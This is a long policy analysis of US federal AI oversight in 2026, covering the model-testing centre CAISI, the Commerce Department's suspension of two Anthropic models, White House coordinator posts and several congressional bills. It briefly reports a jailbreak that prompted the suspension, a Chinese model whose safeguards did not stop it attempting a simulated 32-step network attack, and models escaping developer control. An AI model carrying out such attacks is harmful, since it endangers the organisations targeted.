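The agencies had until 1 August to design the test and the framework for access. They had until 2 July to set up a clearinghouse where companies and government would share and repair software flaws that AI tools find.

The order states explicitly that it authorises no mandatory licence. As Just Security points out, it invokes no statute that could support one.

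Tillipman, who writes about government contracts, thinks the process could become compulsory anyway. An agency buying AI could accept bids only from developers that take part, or score their bids higher. She cites the government's security standard for cloud computing, which began as guidance, became a condition of selling to agencies in practice, and was later made law. The big AI developers all want federal business. CAISI could have supplied the judgement buyers need, and had already agreed in March 2026 to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools.

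She objects mainly that Trump gave the decisive judgement to the NSA when CAISI already had the access agreements and the experience. She accepts that advanced hacking is the NSA's field and that the threat information is secret. She would have CAISI publish the standards and accredited outside testers apply them, with the NSA's secret information in a confidential annex. That division seems sensible for cyberattacks. It matters even more for biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI tests for but the order does not address.

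### Which reports stopped

Within about a week of the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the agencies carried out the order. Some of their colleagues resented this. According to the Wall Street Journal, they thought Trump had told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. Sacks warned that an overzealous process would slow innovation whoever ran it.

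NIST's website shows that the halt was partial, although later accounts describe it as complete. CAISI released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026). Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute. The two teams tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

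CAISI later published practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what its user can do.

The published assessments on NIST's list since the 2025 renaming all concern Chinese models. In late 2026 they included a CAISI report on how dangerous Kimi K3 was, but no equivalent report on GPT-5.6. The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026) outlines his complaint.

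### How Commerce forced two models off the market

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in early June. Fable 5 was the version for the general public (Brennan Center, 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to both.

The immediate cause of the decision was a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written the next day, says the report apparently came from Amazon. The officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous to sell, and no formal test result prompted them to act.

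The legal instrument was a letter that, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere. The department reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules meant to keep American products away from foreign military intelligence services. It never published the letter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The act exempts export-control decisions from the usual requirement of public notice and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court.

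The letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, probably because a public service cannot easily check the nationality of every user. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) described the measure as a licence requirement on public distribution and a significant new use of export powers.

On 26 June a second letter from Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, 19 days after the ban. Mythos 5 remained limited to US institutions that the government had approved.

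Expertise, legal power and the actual decision lay in different places:

| Who | What they knew | Power over the models | Part in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Seems to have tested the affected model days earlier | None | Its director held technical meetings with Anthropic after the ban |
| Commerce Department | How to apply export law | Could require an export licence | Sent both letters |
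| NSA | Cyber threats, including classified intelligence | Could designate a model under the June order, but not block it | Its classified test was not due until August |
| White House staff and the Treasury Secretary | The president's priorities | None of their own | Largely settled the matter |

According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in at the start, including Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of Commerce's export-control work, but not Fall. CAISI's staff included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and met Anthropic's staff the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

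CAISI's tests may have shaped those conversations without reporters hearing about it. But the officials did not have to ask for its results, and CAISI could not publish them to put pressure on anyone. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on a failure to prepare. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he said that officials had dismissed the risks, had not hired the experts they needed, and were now deciding on "vibes". His criticism of the hiring is too sweeping, because the government did employ some experts, although they worked in an office that the decision-makers could ignore.

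### A licensing system without a licensing law

OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the ban. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

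Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, first in an August article for the think tank and later in the legal publication Lawfare. He argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but that together they mean a developer now waits for approval because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view by the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the regime as involuntary in practice.

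OpenAI's own statement says the company had planned an open launch and changed it because officials asked. The request came two weeks after those officials had shut down a competitor's models, so the delay is hard to see as fully voluntary, even though the administration can point out that OpenAI agreed to it and that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But the evidence is two cases in a single month, and an outsider can't tell whether later releases needed the same approval.

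An ordinary licensing law would state which products need a permit, how long officials may take to decide and how a company can appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that such basic matters were still unknown in October. The administration had not disclosed which models its framework covered or who was allowed to read the framework. It was also unclear whether a developer could share a model with foreign governments, which matters to the British institute because it also tests American models.

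Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train for a published test and attackers could learn from it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the threshold that triggers a review and keeping the test itself secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption strength and computer hardware performance. In early November, however, the White House cyber director's office declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

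Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a statute could also give CAISI's findings a formal role in the decision.

### Fall's resignation and the plan to move staff

Members of Congress who wanted answers that summer wrote to different groups of officials. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research again where possible. Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August about the missing director and findings. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) went to six officials: the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios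 and Cairncross. Its five Democratic signatories, named in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026), asked what the policy on access to advanced models was.

Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, when he had been in the post for about three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so CAISI has lacked a full-time leader for most of the new framework's first months.

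The autumn renaming followed from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents but cannot alter a statute. If Congress had written CAISI's name into law, the order would not have changed the legal name.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. The plan became public in the same month as the Super Intelligence Force.

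Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre informally reports to a White House office. Its budget and testing agreements remain in the Commerce Department, so its staff legally answer to managers in Commerce but in practice to the White House office.

### Independence and influence

Critics have some basis for fearing that the White House will tamper with CAISI's findings. The White House has already had a director removed and reports withheld, though nobody has produced an example of a finding that it rewrote. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which officials settle in secret. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

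The June episode gives some support to the opposite hope, that closeness to Trump would make the centre more prominent. An official who worked alongside Cairncross every day would at least have a better chance of being heard. The hope of more money has less support, since Congress would have to appropriate it and the centre's yearly funding was still $10 million in November.

Staying in Commerce did not protect CAISI either. The White House removed Burns, took down the page about the agreements and stopped the reports while CAISI was formally part of NIST and several levels below the president. It could do this because no law gave the director a fixed term or required CAISI to publish anything. Moving three officials would make White House control more direct, and might also give the testers some influence.

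A bill to put CAISI into statute could protect its existence without fixing these weaknesses. Fixing them would depend on whether Congress also specified how the director can be removed, which findings the centre must publish, and who must consider those findings before restricting a model.

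## White House coordinators for weapons, pandemics and AI

The usual alternative to a merger is to leave programmes in their departments and appoint a coordinator close to the president. Since 2007 Congress has created several such posts by statute, including one for weapons of mass destruction and one for pandemics. President Trump has also created one for AI, by announcement.

| | Weapons coordinator | Pandemic office | Super Intelligence Force |
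|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of August 2007 | Act of December 2022 | Presidential announcement, October 2026 |
| Head | Senate-confirmed, with no other federal job | Director whom the president appoints alone | Jay Clayton, who remains Director of National Intelligence |
| Staff | No limit in the statute | Up to 25 employees, plus people on loan | Leaders with other full-time government jobs |
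| Budget powers | Oversees the development of a joint budget | Consults the White House budget office | None announced |
| What happened | President George W. Bush left it empty | Empty from mid-2025, then one official from July 2026 | Report due about 1 February 2027 |

### The weapons coordinator

Congress created the first coordinator post in the act that implemented the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, which President Bush signed on 3 August 2007. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2020), the coordinator was to be the president's principal adviser on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading or reaching terrorists. The job included writing a strategy with measurable targets for each department, leading the work across government and evaluating the results. The programmes stayed in the Energy, Defense,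 State and Homeland Security Departments.

On paper, the coordinator had more control over money than the head of the later pandemic office. The statute required the coordinator to oversee a joint budget for all these programmes and ensure that it reflected the seriousness of the threat. It also mentioned "other appropriate budgetary authorities" without defining them, so it is unclear whether the coordinator could have rejected a department's request. The coordinator could hire staff freely, but could borrow them from another agency only if its head agreed.

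Bush did not fill the post, and in June 2008 the Boston Globe reported that the White House did not intend to do so soon. The administration called a coordinator "unnecessary given extensive coordination and synchronization mechanisms" that the executive branch already had. Reif (2008), in *Time to Name a Coordinator for WMD Proliferation*, argued that the government badly needed a senior official with direct access to the president. He blamed a 2005 reorganisation of the State Department for driving out many of its arms control experts.

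There was some outside evidence against the administration's position. The Partnership for a Secure America, a bipartisan group, gave the government a C in 2008 for preventing terrorism with these weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity, one of the weakest areas was the integration of US programmes against nuclear terrorism, which was the coordinator's job. The leaders of the 9/11 Commission supported the group, so it was not a neutral judge of how well the government had followed the Commission's advice.

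The terms of the post probably also discouraged the White House. Both the coordinator and the deputy needed the Senate's consent, and neither could hold another federal job, so Bush could not simply give the title to a trusted aide. Congress also specified that placing the office in the White House would not affect congressional access to the coordinator's documents and staff. In 2001 the administration had defended Tom Ridge's homeland security post partly because it did not require him to answer to Congress.

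In 2009 President Barack Obama instead gave Gary Samore, a National Security Council aide, a similar coordinating role that did not require Senate confirmation. The statutory office was still in the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code, but no president appears to have nominated anyone to run it.

Congress had made the deputy the acting coordinator whenever the top post was empty. But the president had to nominate the deputy too, so if the president nominated neither, there was no one to fill in as coordinator.

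### The pandemic office

Congress made the next post, director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, easier to fill. It created the office in a law of 29 December 2022, almost three years into the COVID-19 pandemic. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section lets the president appoint the director without Senate confirmation and does not bar the director from holding another job.

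The director advises the president on pandemics and other biological threats, and chairs a working group that includes the Health, Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the budget office. Under the statute, the director must also give agencies "strategic direction" and ensure, as far as feasible, that they act on the lessons of past outbreaks and exercises, but has few means of doing this. The director consults the budget office but has no stated power to change an agency's budget. The section permits agencies to give the director information but does not require them to.

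President Joe Biden's White House set up the office on 21 July 2023, nearly seven months after the law. According to AABB (2023), an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine, it took over the duties of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and doctor who already worked on biodefence at the National Security Council. In April 2024 Biden issued an executive order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, that formally transferred the COVID-19 coordinator's responsibilities to the director and abolished the coordinator's post.

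NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, while an article in Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders describes a team of more than 20 experts. The higher figure may include staff on loan from other agencies.

The former leader credits the office with coordinating the response to outbreaks of mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu. Its staff also mapped the government's investments in vaccines, tests and treatments to find out what the country had and lacked. Each department could have listed its own spending, but someone had to combine the lists to find the gaps. This account comes from someone with an interest in the office's reputation, but a coordinator is well placed to do this kind of work.

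Trump inherited six of the pandemic office's staff in January 2025, and all of them had left by the end of June. NOTUS reports that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, led the office until he resigned. According to Think Global Health, Parker never became its director but ran a separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council, which he left in July. Think Global Health's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and comes from someone who knew the office well. Either way, both the pandemic office and Parker's team were empty by late summer.

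The departing staff had sent the National Security Council their playbook for responding to outbreaks. A former official told NOTUS that people there seemed to have consulted it, but the official did not know how closely they had followed it.

The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of it, on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services. She was the only person working there. A White House spokesperson said that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. Bush's officials had made a similar argument in 2008, saying that existing arrangements were enough.

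Former officials disputed this, and one of them pointed to a missed deadline. In 2025 Trump suspended research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave the White House science office 180 days to issue new guidelines. They were still unfinished more than a year later. The former official blamed turnover at the science office and the National Security Council, and said the government could not make long-term policy across agencies without people to coordinate it. The pandemic office had helped finish similar policies under Biden. Its absence may have contributed to the delay, but the science office was responsible for the guidelines.

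KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as the pandemic office's director on 10 November. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). The pandemic office will have a part-time director if she keeps both jobs, and it may be empty again if she gives up the White House one.

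### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The group has four leaders, according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.
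- Scott Kupor, a vice chair, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service.
- Emil Michael, a vice chair, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton is the administration's second "AI czar". The first, David Sacks, left that job in March and now advises the group from outside government, as does the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

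The group's charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Trump also told it to keep the United States ahead of other countries in AI, so preventing catastrophes is only part of its work. Clayton has already rejected one of the main safety proposals, a coordinated slowdown to give companies more time to evaluate new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

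The first product will be a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. Recommendations on how agencies can respond better using their existing powers should follow. Relying on existing powers makes quick action easier, because agencies could adopt the recommendations without waiting for Congress. But the recommendations would not fix the weaknesses in CAISI's legal position, which need a statute.

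The Force has no legal power of its own over companies or departments. By 16 October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it cannot fine a company that ignores the warning. Its leaders can still use the powers of their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission could investigate a company that misled customers about safety, and Kupor could help agencies hire AI specialists faster. A company therefore has reason to take these leaders' requests seriously, even if it could legally refuse.

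Clayton's authority also varies by agency. As intelligence director he oversees the National Intelligence Program, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so he has some control over what the intelligence agencies spend on AI. He has no such control over the Commerce Department's model testers or the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. Riley does not name the secretaries of those two departments as members of the group. If they are not in it, Clayton will have to negotiate with them separately or ask Wiles or Trump to intervene.

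The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. It also organises the department's own AI investigations and court cases under officials chosen by the attorney general, so the department's prosecutors do not work for Clayton.

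Much of the checking will fall to the companies. In the September agreement, which Trump called morally binding, they promised to monitor their models' abilities, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee their internal safety teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, said on 4 December that company representatives had met government officials to discuss the next steps. The teams and auditors are due by the end of the year, and the companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The Force's report is due a day later, so it can contain little evidence on whether the committee works.

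### Why coordinators depend on the president

Suppose a White House coordinator wants the Energy Department to spend $20 million on testing whether AI models reveal nuclear weapons secrets, but the energy secretary would rather spend it on a new building. The coordinator can try to persuade the secretary, then the budget office, and finally the president. If the president agrees, the department asks Congress for the money. If the president is busy or does not care, the secretary can keep the building in the budget by waiting.

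Departments can usually guess whether the president will back a White House coordinator in a dispute. A coordinator who sees the president every day may never have to appeal to him or her, because a cabinet secretary who expects to lose will give way early. If the president loses interest, the same coordinator may struggle to get officials to attend a meeting.

Budget authority makes a coordinator somewhat less dependent on the president's support. The White House drug policy director, for instance, reviews departments' drug budgets and can formally declare them inadequate. The president can still overrule the director, but a department cannot get its way just by ignoring the objection.

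Even strong powers are useless if nobody holds the post. Think Global Health argues that the administration was legally required to maintain the pandemic office, and Congress clearly intended it to exist. But the statute sets no deadline for appointing a director, and it caps staff at 25 without setting a minimum. It would also be hard to find someone with the right to sue over the vacancy. Congress can hold hearings or use other spending to put pressure on the president, but it cannot appoint a director itself.

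Bush left the weapons post, which required Senate confirmation, empty. The pandemic post did not require confirmation, and Biden filled it within months. Dropping the requirement helped at first, but Biden also wanted the office. Trump left the pandemic office without a director for well over a year, even though the post still did not require confirmation.

### The case for a coordinator

A president can appoint a coordinator quickly. Clayton's group was working 12 days after Trump announced it, whereas the Pentagon took almost a year to prepare the merger that created the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

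Appointing a coordinator also causes little disruption, unlike the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. Nobody has to change employer, move office or adopt a new payroll system, and agencies can carry on with their work while the coordinator settles in. A failed coordinator does less damage too. When the pandemic office emptied, the health agencies kept their own laboratories, staff and legal duties, although they lost people who had helped them work together.

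The strongest argument for a White House coordinator is that the role can cover work that no realistic merger would combine. The weapons coordinator's strategy, for example, was supposed to cover the State Department's diplomats, the Pentagon's threat reduction programmes and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Even a large merged department would have to coordinate with outside bodies doing relevant work. Departments of equal rank also sometimes need someone to settle their disputes or, as one former official told NOTUS, to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

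A coordinator is therefore most useful when the agencies already have enough experts, money and legal power but are using them badly. Clayton could help CAISI's testers get their findings to the president, but only Congress can give CAISI a larger appropriation or the power to demand access to models.

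## Bills and proposals for a US office set up by statute, 2024 to 2026

Since December 2024, members of Congress have made at least five proposals for a statute on federal AI oversight. None had become law by early December 2026. Two Senate bills would have required a government test or review of models before release. The House proposals of 2026 rely more on voluntary tests, company reports and private auditors.

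| Bill | Legal basis | Head | Money authorised | Powers | Moved in from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Act creating an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce | Under secretary, Senate-confirmed | $50 million, no year stated | Could prohibit a model's deployment | Staff on loan from eight agencies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Act creating a testing programme in Energy, seven-year sunset | Secretary of energy | No sum | Compulsory testing before deployment | Nothing |
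| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Act establishing CAISI in Commerce, three-year sunset | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Tests models; licenses private auditors | Nothing |
| H.R. 9363, June 2026 | Act establishing the centre in NIST, five-year sunset | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Voluntary testing; no regulatory power | Nothing |
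| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | One line in the bill's definitions, no sunset | Under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | No sum; registration fees only | Writes rules and licenses auditors; the commerce secretary may suspend a model | Nothing |

None of the five bills would transfer an existing programme from another department. The Commerce Department could give a new centre CAISI's staff and testing agreements without further legislation, because it already has them. But the NSA, CISA and the weapons laboratories would keep their AI work under all five.

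### Two Senate bills with compulsory reviews

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. The review had four steps:

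1. The new office would design a test of how much a model added to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat.
2. A developer would run the test before deploying the model and send in the results.
3. The under secretary could then open a review, with 90 days to finish it.
4. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger, the under secretary could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

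Of the five bills, only S. 5616 would let the head of a specialised office block a model. That person would need the Senate's consent and experience in national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill also required eight agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more. This rule was stronger than the arrangement for the CWMD Office, which departments could refuse to lend experts to, but eight people would not have been able to do much.

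The bill had two large gaps. It covered only models that a developer made available outside the company, so a developer could have kept using a prohibited model internally. It also would not have let the office require tests for other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

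Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part before deploying them. A developer that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

### How one centre became two

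On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have made CAISI both the government's model tester and the supervisor of private auditors. It gave the centre's director 27 duties, some of which, such as keeping a list of occupations that need AI training, had little to do with catastrophic risk.

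The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered schools, workforce programmes and research funding. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split most of the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handled its subject.

The testing centre went into H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee could consider because it oversees NIST. The safety rules and auditors went into the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. That bill does not mention CAISI and assigns the auditors to a new under secretary instead. Committee jurisdiction is probably a major reason a plan for one office became a plan for two.

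The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the bill that went before the committee, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test models under voluntary agreements, in classified or unclassified settings, and would have no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill would entitle the centre's director to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would fix one of the problems of June 2026, when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models and CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence. The June draft contained the same provision.

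H.R. 9363 would do less to protect the office from political pressure. The director would have no fixed term and would be allowed, but not required, to publish evaluations. The White House could still threaten to have the director dismissed if it wanted a report withheld.

Splitting the draft could also keep the testers' evidence from the regulator. H.R. 9363 bars any government from using information a developer gives the centre as a basis for regulating that developer's related activities. This is sensible, since developers might refuse voluntary tests if the results could be used against them. But suppose Congress passed both bills as written, and the centre then found that a model could help someone design a pathogen. If the commerce secretary suspended the model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that the secretary had no right to rely on that test. Congress could avoid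 this by adding an exception for emergencies.

### Why H.R. 9363 stopped at $20 million

The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million a year insufficient for the centre's duties. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment.

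Brian Babin, the Science Committee's Republican chair, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to undermine the bill's progress. He promised to work on the number later. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer attributed the limit to a House procedural rule that kept the bill under the Appropriations Committee's ceiling.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has estimated that an enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. H.R. 9363 would authorise $120 million over six years. That total is less than the lowest set-up estimate, and the average of $20 million a year is less than a third of the lowest estimate for running costs.

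The June draft came much closer to covering the centre's estimated costs. Its $100 million a year is within the range for running costs, but the $300 million it authorised over three years is less than the lowest estimate for setting up and running the centre, which is $356 million. Fees could have made up the difference, because the draft let the director charge auditors and large developers enough to recover the centre's costs and spend the money without waiting for an appropriation.

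These estimates are for a larger organisation than CAISI, whose annual appropriation is $10 million. $20 million would therefore still be a useful increase, though Congress could appropriate less.

H.R. 9363 would also let the centre hire at most 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on pay and recruitment. Each could earn up to the vice president's salary, which helps the centre compete with AI companies but is of limited use with so few posts. S. 5616 allowed 50 employees outside the civil service rules, and NNSA may now fill 1,200 posts under its own special rules. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap of 15 but withdrew that too.

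If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would expire in December 2031, although the authorisation would run until September 2032. As with the CWMD Office, the centre would close if Congress did nothing.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-line office

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would give an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security most of the work of preventing such incidents.

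The bill's definitions cover this post in a single line, under which the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. The bill does not establish an office around the under secretary, authorise money for one or give it special hiring powers. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need the Senate's consent.

The under secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to issue three sets of rules:

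- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which are their written plans for managing catastrophic risk
- procedures for licensing and supervising private auditors
- criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new report or explanation

By the same date, the under secretary would have to set up confidential channels for reports of safety incidents and catastrophic risks. Each set of rules would have to go through public notice and comment. If it took two months to choose the under secretary and two more to collect comments, the staff would have about two months left to write and revise all three sets. The under secretary would have no budget for those staff and would probably have to borrow them from CAISI or elsewhere in Commerce.

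Under the bill, the under secretary could charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, but not the cost of writing rules, reading incident reports or licensing auditors. Unlike the June draft, the bill does not let the office spend its fees without an appropriation.

Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, the office would have to ask Congress to extend the law to those models.

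Some of this may be unfinished drafting, because the bill refers in several places to lettered subsections of its definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The bill is stricter than the June draft in some respects. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November that replaces the single line with an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting. Developers would also face new rules on disclosing and auditing recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors with few people taking part.

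Senate confirmation would let senators question the nominee to head the office and reject an unqualified one. It could also leave the post empty for months, or permanently if the president did not want to fill it, as happened with the White House weapons coordinator. If the revised bill keeps the 180-day deadlines, it will need to specify who can issue the rules while the post is vacant.

### Who could issue an emergency order

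Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. The power would cover a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its release, which would fill one of the gaps in S. 5616.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding.

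If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing on 5 March, the secretary would have to decide the case by 4 April and would bear the burden of justifying the order. If the secretary upheld the order on 4 April, it would lapse on 11 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on 8 April would last until 7 July. Without a hearing, a provisional order could last at most 45 days.

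The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. Before a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

Under this process, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic written reasons for the June 2026 ban on its models and send the order to Congress within three days. But the ban on Fable 5 lasted only 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it. In that case, Commerce would have had to publish only the decision lifting the order, and the company could not have obtained an ordinary court ruling.

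The bill also has a loophole that could let the secretary issue a final order without a technical assessment. If the secretary has published methods for judging these risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish any.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. Commerce could still claim a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

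### What the private auditors would do

The office would not have to test models itself. The FRONTIER Act assigns much of the checking to outside auditors, with heavier duties for bigger companies:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
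| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

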